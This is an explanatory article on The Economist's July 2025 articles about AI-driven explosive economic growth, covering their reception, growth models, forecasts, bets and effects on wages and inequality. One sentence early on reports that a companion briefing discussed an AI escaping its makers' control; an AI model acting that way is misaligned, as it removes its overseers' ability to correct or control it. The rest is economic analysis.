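# The Economist's July 2025 articles on AI and explosive economic growth

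## What The Economist published in July 2025, and how it was received

In its issue of 26 July 2025, The Economist, a British weekly newspaper, published three articles about what would follow if artificial intelligence (AI) overtook people at most intellectual work. "The economics of superintelligence", the main article, was a leader, an unsigned editorial stating the newspaper's view. Two long analytical pieces, which The Economist calls briefings, accompanied it. One was "What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?" and the other covered the technology's risks. The description below relies on published summaries and passages quoted by other writers, not on the full texts.

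### The articles and their argument

The articles' premise came from the heads of the AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought it "now in sight". Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who writes a blog on innovation and technology, quoted both statements alongside long passages from The Economist. The leader-writer took the companies' claim to be that AI will be better than the average person at all cognitive tasks within a few years. Readers "do not need to put high odds on them being right", the leader-writer argued, to see that the claim needs thinking through. If the companies were right, the leader-writer expected effects on a par with "anything in the history of the world economy".

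The newspaper therefore argued that very capable AI would cause an economic upheaval, but left open whether such AI would arrive. This is a useful question even for someone who gives the AI companies a one-in-ten chance of being right, because they still have reason to ask what would happen to wages or government debt if the companies were. Evidence that today's AI is worse than advertised does not refute this conditional argument. However, an economist could still object that even very capable AI would not cause an upheaval, and this objection matters a good deal to how the articles were received.

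The package did lean towards the forecast of explosive growth, though. In The Economist's newsletter to subscribers, the editor wrote with little hedging that conversations with leading AI developers had left her "dizzy at the scale of change that is imminent", and she called the economic consequences "astonishing, and underappreciated". The growth briefing was more cautious. It opened by attributing the forecast to "the evangelists of Silicon Valley" and granting that it might sound preposterous, and it acknowledged near the end that financial markets were very far from pricing it in. But it closed by saying that AI had outrun forecasts of its abilities for most of a decade, and that if the consensus about its economic effects was equally behind, investors and everyone else were "in for a big surprise".

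According to the editor, the companion briefing on risk covered terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons and an AI that escapes its makers' control. The editor added that many of the pioneers were privately nervous about the pace but felt unable to slow down, because they believed the first company or country to reach superintelligence would have a lead that nobody else could overcome.

The Economist prints its articles without bylines, but the Society of Professional Economists named Henry Curr, the economics editor, as the writer of the growth briefing when it considered the piece for a prize. According to an OECD speaker's biography, Curr has led the newspaper's economics coverage since 2018 and writes most of its economics leaders. He plausibly wrote this leader too, though this is a guess.

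Curr's briefing focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI "capable of outperforming most people at most desk jobs". This is a lower bar than the leader's "all cognitive tasks", and well below superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond the best humans. The newsletter switched from one term to the other within two paragraphs. The distinction matters because an AI that does most desk jobs leaves nursing, building and plumbing to people, and whether such work would hold back the whole economy is one of the main disputes about explosive growth.

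### What counts as explosive growth

The growth rate Curr reported from Silicon Valley was 20-30% a year or more. World growth averaged 2.8% a year in the 20th century, according to illuminem's summary of the briefing (illuminem is a sustainability news site). These rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy growing at a steady yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

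| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 25 years | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | 95 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | about 700 times |

So the change that took a generation in the 20th century would take less time than a university degree. The right-hand column also gives some reason to think that explosive growth would be temporary. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth*, a sceptical essay, cites the historian Ian Morris's remark that even another century of 3.5% growth implies a transformed world. (Output would reach about 31 times its present level.) Morris doubted that the planet has enough of the resources we use now to simply scale up today's economy by that much.

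Researchers who used the term before The Economist mostly set the threshold at the top of Curr's range. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined it as growth above 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, published a month before the Economist package, used the same figure. The difference between 20% and 30% matters because, in their simulations, growth could pass 20% once AI had automated about 30% of economically useful tasks, while 30% growth required automating roughly 50-70% of them.

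Curr answered the charge of absurdity with a historical point made by Silicon Valley's optimists, that for most of human history the idea of any economic growth would have seemed just as strange. Davidson develops the point further, arguing that output per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but that world growth has sped up a great deal over 10,000 years. How outlandish 20% growth looks depends mostly on which of those two records one extrapolates from.

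Curr also wrote in the briefing that markets for labour, goods, services and financial assets would be upended, and that "a booming but workerless economy may be humanity's ultimate destination". In such an economy, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, would shrink towards zero. According to Erickson's *From Steam Engines to Superintelligence*, a local business group's paraphrase of the briefing, interest rates could soar and share prices could rise or fall.

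### First reactions

The day after the issue's date, the technology newsletter Exponential View wrote that The Economist's cover featured the prospect of "machines that automate the generation of ideas", according to an excerpt on the aggregator Ground News (2025). The best-known mention by an economist came from Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who posted a paragraph of the briefing on his blog Marginal Revolution under the heading *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*. He called the piece "of interest throughout", without further comment.

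Cowen's notice is weak evidence of endorsement. He was one of the briefing's interviewees, and he chose the paragraph in which he explains why change will come more slowly than the technology allows (energy, regulation and "human stupidity" get in the way). A notice from POID, a research programme at the London School of Economics, also passed on the briefing's doubts about explosive growth. *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* consists of the passage in which Curr cites the school's Philippe Aghion on the possibility that even a superintelligence might run out of ideas to find.

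Wladawsky-Berger summarised the articles respectfully, then cited sceptics from elsewhere. One was Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal, who argued that superintelligence was not close. Mims drew on *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which six Apple researchers tested "reasoning" models, AI systems that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Ordinary models did better on easy problems, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on hard ones.

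This bears on whether AGI will arrive soon, which the leader left open, so it does not rebut The Economist. It is also weak evidence by now, since it concerns models from the first half of 2025.

His other sceptic was Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel-winning economist at MIT, who expects AI to add no more than about 1% to American output over a decade. Acemoglu took the fifth of work tasks that researchers judged exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. His estimate is for AI that does little of the economy's work, whereas Curr asked about AI that does most desk jobs. Someone could therefore accept both Acemoglu's estimate and the figure of 20% a year.

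On 5 November the Society of Professional Economists (SPE), a British body, named Curr's briefing as one of five finalists for its annual prize for writing in business economics (*2025 Rybczynski Prize Shortlist Announced*, 2025). The other finalists wrote about tariffs, global ageing, the financial value of news and the trading of uncertainty as an asset. The winner was to receive £5,000 at a dinner on 17 November. SPE's *Rybczynski Prize essays* lists Curr as the winner for 2020/21, but it stops at 2023/24 and so doesn't give the 2025 result. The shortlisting means that professional economists thought the briefing was a good piece of economics, but it doesn't show whether they expected growth to reach 20%.

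### The question and the forecast

Point-by-point replies to the articles are hard to find. Economists and AI researchers mostly continued an argument they were already having, and that argument shows how far the mainstream has moved.

When the issue came out, explosive growth was a minority position. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen estimates of how much AI would add to yearly growth, all but one of them from before The Economist's cover. Twelve come to less than three percentage points. The other two are a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth reaches about 18% a year, and one from the research group Epoch AI, at 30%. Even Ege Erdil, lead author of the Epoch model, said that he did not personally expect 30% average growth in America over the next ten years. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the same model, complained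 that highly confident scepticism was "currently dominant in the economic profession". They thought it a mistake to put the chance of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99%.

The best evidence of what economists now think comes from a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, just after the articles. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, along with AI specialists, proven forecasters and members of the public, to predict American growth. The survey, which took about eight hours to complete, happens to match The Economist's conditional closely. Respondents first gave an all-things-considered forecast, then one for a world in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks at no greater cost. That premise is stronger than Curr's,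 which concerned desk jobs.

The economists gave this "rapid" scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast without assuming any particular scenario was growth of 2.5% a year. In the rapid scenario, it rose to 3.3% for the late 2020s and 3.5% for the late 2040s. They saw only a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 7% in the late 2040s. AI specialists had a higher median forecast of 5.3%, and some of them forecast well over 10%. No group's median was close to 20%.

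Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who returned to the subject when the survey appeared, noted that annual growth of 3.5% would leave the American economy about a quarter larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5%. At 3.5%, the economy would still take 20 years to double, while Silicon Valley's optimists speak of three or four years.

These forecasts are a stronger objection to the leader than scepticism about AI was. The leader-writer asked readers to set aside their doubts about the technology and follow the economics. The economists in the survey did so, at least on paper, and forecast growth at rates seen in the years after the second world war. Cunningham had held that the two camps agree on the economics and disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues found instead that most of the disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what such AI would do to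 the economy.

There are reasons for some caution about the survey results. The researchers contacted thousands of experts, and those who finished were younger and more likely to be European than the economists invited, though the results are reweighted for experience and region. Only two respondents came from the group of famous economists that the researchers also sought. The question was about America, not the world. The researchers also told respondents to consider that regulation, social norms and slow adoption might delay the use of AI, so their 3.5% forecast allows for such delays. A respondent could think 20% growth technically possible and still have answered 3.5%.

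The question now has a secure place in academic economics. In an introduction published by America's National Bureau of Economic Research, Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek write of "perhaps the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution". They specialise in the economics of AI and may not represent the wider profession, but the bureau is as mainstream a publisher as economics has. The Economist can't take much credit for this, because specialists had been debating the question for years before its cover brought the debate to general readers. Aghion's paper dates from 2017 and Davidson's report from 2021.

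A year later, forecasts still varied widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reported that estimates in May 2026 ranged from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year. In July 2026, Pethokoukis's *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* still described a split between San Francisco optimists who expect a break with the past and east-coast economists who see the early days of a build-out. The underlying problem is that the paths output takes in growth models are "radically assumption-sensitive", as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) puts it in an overview of the growth literature.

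## Whether AI could raise growth to 20% a year or more

Textbook growth models allow growth of 20% a year if one assumption is changed so that machines can do people's work. Economists disagree about how much work machines could take over, and how much the work still left to people would slow the rest of the economy.

### When machines replace labour

In the textbook model, firms produce output *Y* with capital *K* (machines, buildings and software) and labour *L*. If the number of workers never changes, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, since the same people have to run all of them. More machines also wear out every year. Eventually saving only pays for replacements, and growth stops unless technology improves. Rich countries have avoided this by making labour about 2% more productive each year, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative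 AI*, a review of the theory.

If machines could do everything that workers do, a shortage of workers would no longer matter, and output would be

*Y* = *AK*

where *A* is the yearly output from each unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe *A* as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If people save a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

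*sA* − *d*

This rate doesn't fall as machines pile up. It doesn't rise either, as long as *A* stays the same.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use round numbers for today's economy: investment of 20% of output, depreciation of 5% a year, and capital worth 2.5 years of output, so *A*, the output per unit of capital, is 0.4. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. Machines that replaced all workers but yielded no more than today's capital would therefore leave growth about where it is. For growth of 20%, *A* has to be 1.25, which means that a machine must earn back its cost in under ten months instead of 30. Doubling investment to 40% of output would lengthen this to about 19 months. Such a fast return would be hard for power stations to achieve, though perhaps less hard for AI chips.

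Growth can accelerate only if *A* keeps rising. AI could raise *A* by doing research, but new ideas get harder to find. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that a permanent 10% increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 3.5%. Growth keeps accelerating if those extra ideas raise output by more than 10%, because the extra output can then pay for an even larger increase in research. If they raise output by less, the feedback fades.

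FAI considers the sharp fall in research productivity a severe problem for forecasts of explosive growth. Erdil and co-author Tamay Besiroglu included the measured fall in their own model and still found that explosive growth was possible. FAI replies that they needed "mammoth assumptions" to reach that result. Neither side has seen an economy in which machines do the research, so the historical estimates may not apply to one.

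Growth could reach 20% a year even though AI can't make more land. Trammell and Korinek point out that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. In their model with a fixed stock of land earning 5% of income, growth eventually stops accelerating and settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 times today. Technical progress of 1% a year would then give growth of 20%, which is within the range forecast in Silicon Valley. This result assumes that machines can substitute for land fairly well. If they can't, the fixed supply of land eventually halts growth.

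### Epoch AI's simulation

Full automation is a distant limit, so it is more useful to study the transition. Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) simulates AI taking over tasks gradually. The AI workforce grows as companies make more and better chips and improve their algorithms. It might double in a couple of years, which a country's human workforce can't do, and Potlogea and Ho see this as the main reason standard models produce explosive growth.

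They had not expected growth to take off with only 30% of tasks automated, so they added three obstacles to the model to slow it. AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how far automation could go, and workers who lost tasks to AI could not move to other ones. With these obstacles, growth at 40% automation was 12% a year, about the peak rate of East Asia's economies in the 20th century. Growth still became explosive around the point where AI could do every task.

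GATE's default settings also gave 23% growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely, and investment far beyond what companies are spending. The model leaves out slow adoption, the robots that manual work would need, and market power, all of which would probably reduce growth. It also leaves out general technical progress and AI that rapidly improves its own software, which would raise growth. Since its own makers don't believe its result for 2027, the model is weak evidence about when growth would accelerate. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that bottlenecks have to be severe to keep growth near 3% once AI can do a large share of all work.

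### Work that is essential and hard to improve

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. Tyler Cowen's examples of energy, regulation and "human stupidity" form an informal list of such constraints.

The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and axles. Below one, every task is essential, and the scarce ones limit total output. At one or above, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited.

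Suppose AI eliminates the cost of tasks that now account for 30% of all spending. If tasks can't substitute for each other, the workers and machines that did those tasks move to the remaining ones, which go from using 70% of the economy's resources to using all of them. Output can then rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is between zero and one, firms also use more of the free tasks in place of expensive ones, and the factor becomes (1/0.7)^(1/(1 − σ)).

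| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers and machines move | Output if they stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 times | no change |
| 0.3 | 1.66 times | 1.17 times |
| 0.5 | 2.04 times | 1.43 times |
| 0.75 | 4.2 times | 2.9 times |

Each figure is a single rise in the level of output. After that rise, further improvement in the free tasks adds nothing, and growth depends on progress in the remaining tasks. Those tasks also take a growing share of spending, because work whose productivity doesn't improve becomes relatively more expensive. Economists call this cost disease. But a single rise can look explosive while it lasts, if it happens quickly. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, while output that doubles over 15 years grows by less than 5% a year.

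Jones and Tonetti use the right-hand column's assumption in their best-known example. They suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, infinitely well. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by just 18%. If the office workers and their equipment could all move to other work and be as useful there, output would rise by 78%. Many of them couldn't, at least not quickly, so the true figure is presumably between the two.

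The elasticity is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3, and GATE's default works out at about 0.6. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which they trace to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, but acknowledge that other estimates are above one.

The history of computing supports the sceptics. Charles Jones, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), says a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year throughout that period. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, adds that computers' share of national income has fallen even as they have spread everywhere, because their prices fell so fast. We would expect this if tasks that computers don't do were limiting growth. But computers did only some tasks, and the optimists'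 claim is about a technology that does nearly all of them.

Acemoglu's estimate of about 1% over ten years comes from similar accounting. He adds up AI's cost savings task by task, weighting each by its share of spending. His total is small because he assumes AI will change only 4.6% of tasks in a decade. Even if those tasks became free, output would rise by only 5-10% under the formula above. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, found a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with his less than 0.1. The 4.6% figure dates from 2024 and now looks low. In the mildest of three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030.

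### A slow explosion

Growth could accelerate for decades without exploding if bottlenecks disappear one at a time. Jones and Tonetti simulate this in a model where better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks that produce ideas for still better machines.

Jones and Tonetti run their model at two speeds. In the first run, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, the rate they estimate for American business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means that the equations no longer describe an economy. Jones and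 Tonetti regard the two runs as extremes, and even in the faster one, growth stays well below 20% until after 2040.

A permanent bottleneck would not necessarily prevent a long boom. Suppose people must always do 5% of the work, such as comforting a patient with dementia through the night. Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of 0.3, limits the gain from automating the rest to 3.6 times today's output. This again assumes that everyone else stays idle. If all the released workers and machines were equally useful in the last 5%, the limit would be about 72 times, enough for more than 20 years of growth at 20%. That limit is far too high, because machines such as bulldozers can't comfort patients, but it shows that the gain depends heavily on whether displaced people can do the remaining work.

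The estimates are also less certain than the equations make them look. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each period. They call this their "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT's rate of automation was twice the true one, their minimum estimate of how fast machines have outpaced people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

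Critics dispute the assumed speed of automation more than the logic of bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog whose author heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will happen "earlier than he's willing to imagine". The post puts the 2040 figure in Jones's fastest case at 13%, up from nearly 10% in the March draft. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to an even slower version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion became detectable some time after 2100. Coey attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. The quick revisions suggest that small changes in assumptions matter about as much as that disagreement.

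### Three scenarios for 2030

Charles Jones also co-wrote the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Each scenario multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of that work in which people use it, and then by the productivity gain from each use. AI either helps a worker or does the job alone. The team chose the values for 2030 and attached no probabilities to them.

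| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Growth over the year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

A model co-written by the leading theorist of bottlenecks reaches 15% growth within four years if AI does about half of today's cognitive work by then. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in that scenario. The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's likely abilities and use. When it ran the median answers through the model, the results were close to the "substantial" scenario.

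Almost none of the extreme scenario's growth comes from faster science. AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, partly because research gains take decades to build up and partly because the model leaves out the effect of new ideas on AI itself. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their research effect a likely lower bound. The 15.4% reflects a large one-off rise concentrated in a few years, and the model stops in 2030, so it can't show whether such growth would last. Reaching 15.4% also requires a capital stock 56% larger than without AI. However, the model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics, which would widen the range of work AI could do.

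### Moll and Imas, and the bets

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) answer "Probably not", though they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. They think growth above 10% in rich countries is extremely unlikely over the next 10-15 years and suggest 4-5% as a reasonable baseline, with enormous uncertainty. They are responding to optimists including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has spoken of 10-15% growth, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

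Moll and Imas argue that people misjudge growth rates and should think about levels instead. Even being twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year. For double-digit growth, they say, five assumptions must all hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, rather than on human company, scarce materials or messy jobs that resist automation.
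- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology itself advance explosively.

The second condition concerns cost disease again, and is probably the strongest of the five. The fifth, explosive research, looks unnecessary for a short burst of growth. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches double digits with very little contribution from research, and in Trammell and Korinek's review, automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically. Explosive research matters more for keeping growth high. The list is still a useful reminder that many things have to go right at once, but double-digit growth is more likely than it would be if all five conditions were needed.

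Moll has put money on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho (not the Anson Ho of Epoch AI). MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the earlier peak stops a rebound from a recession from counting. At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even at a 20% chance of such growth. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side lower, so the odds don't measure either side's forecast. An earlier wager, reproduced in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, sets a higher bar and allows more time. Matthew Barnett wins it against Ted Sanders if world output or energy use rises 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043.

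### Growth so far

This acceleration is not yet visible in the statistics. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1% that forecasters expected, according to *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026), a Chinese commentary published by Huxiu. The investor Cathie Wood responded that use of AI had grown 25-fold in a year and would probably push growth into double digits. But Huxiu reports that her firm assumes productivity growth of 5-7% and about 1% more labour, which add up to 6-8%. Huxiu also objects that GDP measures value added rather than activity, and points to the fibre-optic cable that lay idle for years after the dotcom boom.

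Productivity figures don't show an AI boom either, as Messer (2026) notes in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, a Fortune commentary from October. In July the Nobel-winning economist Christopher Pissarides said he saw almost no evidence of AI clearly raising productivity, according to TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, does credit AI with holding world growth near 3%, as Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*. But that effect comes from spending on AI, which counts towards GDP whether or not the technology makes anyone more productive.

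The lack of a boom so far is little evidence of which scenario is coming. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work. With a gain of about 35% each time it was used, their formula puts AI's contribution to productivity at roughly 0.3% in total since 2024, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the data. Their scenarios barely diverge before the end of 2027. Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that how quickly AI's abilities are growing and how fast businesses are adopting them will become clear over the next year or two.

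## What explosive growth would do to wages, inequality and public policy

A low labour share doesn't have to mean low pay, though Curr's phrase "a booming but workerless economy" suggests mass poverty. Total pay is output multiplied by the labour share. If output grows tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 20%, total pay rises 3.3-fold (10 × 20/60). Total pay falls only if the labour share shrinks faster than output grows. Trammell and Korinek conclude that theory alone can't determine which would change faster, because this depends on how closely machines can replace people and on which technologies improve.

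### If AI can do everything a worker does

An employer won't pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If an AI system can do an hour of a translator's work for $5, the translator can't charge more than $5, except to customers who prefer a human. This cap on wages falls as computing gets cheaper.

It falls more slowly than the price of the machines, though. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms can use capital either as ordinary equipment or as robots that replace workers one for one. With other technology unchanged, the wage is proportional to

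*θ*^(−*α*)

where *θ* is the number of robots that a unit of capital buys and *α* is equipment's share of income. With *α* at a third, halving the price of a robot lowers wages by about 21%, not 50%. Cheaper robots make investment more profitable, so investors expect a higher return on the capital tied up in each one, and this keeps up the cost of using it. General technical progress of 26% would cancel the loss.

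Wages don't have to fall. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants with the same skills as the native population. Such immigrants leave wages unchanged once firms have built enough workplaces and equipment for everyone. Wages fall when better robots draw investment away from the tools that make human workers productive. Scarce land lowers wages further, because people and robots compete for it. If robots replace people perfectly and only the robots improve, wages eventually fall towards zero.

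### If the economy still needs people

Wages can soar if machines are good but imperfect replacements for people. William Nordhaus, a Nobel-winning economist, made this point in a 2021 paper on whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point beyond which growth accelerates sharply. As Trammell and Korinek explain, capital becomes immensely plentiful and makes human work more valuable, even if it helps workers only slightly. When all growth comes from more or better machines, wages rise in proportion to

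*Y*^(1/*σ*)

where *Y* is output and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, here between machines and people. The formula gives these results for a tenfold rise in output:

| Elasticity between machines and people | Wages | Labour share (60% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 28% |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 19% |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 10% |
| Unlimited (perfect replacement) | no change | 6% |

An elasticity of about 1.9 produces the 3.3-fold rise in the opening example. Most estimates for today's economy are one or lower, so the table describes an economy that AI has already changed a great deal. Land matters less here than under perfect replacement. If land earns 5% of income, wages keep rising unless the elasticity is above 20.

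However, wages could rise at first and still fall later. In a model by Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation spreads, because people concentrate on the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do. Wages then fall if automation outpaces the supply of machines, because some people are then doing work that a machine could do, and competition for jobs spreads the wage cap to everyone. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, but think the later fall depends on exactly how the economy reaches full automation.

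People might also keep some jobs because customers want a human. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. People still spend money on sailboats even though motorboats exist, but nobody can predict how much they would pay for services provided by humans.

### If AI takes over only desk work

This is the closest match to Curr's definition of AGI. Displaced office workers would look for jobs as carers, drivers or electricians. Their arrival would lower pay in those occupations, but greater demand for the same services would raise it.

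Ignoring the cost of materials, a plumber's average income is total spending on plumbing divided by the number of plumbers. If the number of plumbers rises by 50%, their average income falls by a third if spending stays the same and rises by a third if spending doubles.

Spending could rise a lot. i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic* gives the example of construction, where faster design and permitting make more projects viable, and those projects still need electricians and building crews. People who have grown rich from AI shares would also renovate houses, eat out and hire tutors. How much this helps wages depends on what they buy, since a restaurant meal takes far more human work than a subscription to AI-made films. The cost disease that might hold back growth would also support wages, because it moves spending towards work that people do.

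The gains would be uneven. Delivery drivers' pay would come under pressure first, because many people can take up the job within weeks, while electricians' training would protect them for years. Workers who can't learn the skills that growing occupations require would lose out even if average pay rose.

AI would also change pay within the desk jobs that survive. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as the number of jobs. In their earlier work, which Korinek and colleagues summarise, automating the easy parts of a job raises its pay, while automating the expert parts lowers it. If AI filled in a solicitor's forms, the remaining work would need more legal skill and pay better. If AI supplied the legal judgement and left only the forms to fill in, many more people could do the job and it would pay less.

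According to Trammell and Korinek's survey of the evidence, today's AI has narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers in coding, customer service and writing, but widened it in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

### Cheap goods and expensive services

Average income would become a poor guide to how people live. Harford noted in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) that cost disease has already moved spending towards health care, education and restaurant meals. Explosive growth could make the price gap between machine-made goods and human services far wider than it has ever been.

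Suppose a household earns $100 and spends half of it on goods that AI can make and half on human services such as childcare. The price of the goods falls by 90%, while wages in services triple and service prices triple with them. The household's old purchases now cost $155, of which $150 goes on services. A nurse whose pay has tripled to $300 can buy nearly twice as much as before. An office worker still earning $100 can afford about 65% of the old purchases, or many more gadgets and much less childcare. Average income might meanwhile have risen several times over, with most of the increase going to owners of capital.

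On the other hand, people who use AI at home for tutoring or medical advice may live better even if their measured income doesn't rise. Korinek and colleagues note that such use lies largely outside GDP. The benefit would be greatest where AI replaces a service that has become expensive.

### Jobs and pay in the 2030 scenarios

The scenarios by Korinek, Jones and their colleagues quantify the desk-work case. The first two rows of the table come from their model, with the labour shares as reported by i-SCOOP. The last two rows follow from the first two by arithmetic, assuming the labour share would have stayed at 60% without AI.

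| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay compared with no AI | 0.6% higher | 1.3% higher | about the same |
| Income from capital compared with no AI | 3% higher | 19% higher | 81% higher |

In the extreme scenario, the economy becomes about a third larger and owners of capital receive all of the gain. Workers as a group earn what they would have earned without AI, but pay shifts from cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) to other work. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages elsewhere end up 34% higher. Axios reports that white-collar employment falls by more than 20%, compared with about 4% in the substantial scenario. Unemployment reaches nearly 12%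 overall and nearly 20% among cognitive workers.

Capital does so well partly because the model stops in 2030. Firms need time to build machines, and machines earn high returns while they are scarce. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard models capital eventually becomes plentiful, its return drops back to normal and the productivity gains go to wages. This result assumes that the economy still needs people for something, so it doesn't apply to Trammell and Korinek's economy, where machines can replace everyone.

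If firms are slow to cut pay, more cognitive workers lose their jobs.

The extreme scenario may still overstate how well workers would fare. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. The model also leaves out the possibility that unemployed people could cause a recession by spending less, an omission that Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) emphasises. And the 34% gain for manual and service workers assumes no rapid progress in robotics. On the other hand, the model does not include government help, and the extreme scenario assumes that AI spreads faster than most forecasters expect.

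### Jobs and pay so far

Nothing like this has happened yet. Korinek and colleagues call AI's effects on the labour market so far "relatively muted", even though its use has grown rapidly, and describe the evidence on starting pay in occupations exposed to AI as mixed. Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, said that unemployment is low, layoffs are few and nominal wages are growing solidly, according to Newsquawk's *Fed Chair Warsh says if we get policy right and we will*. Nominal wages aren't adjusted for inflation, so their growth alone doesn't show that workers can buy more.

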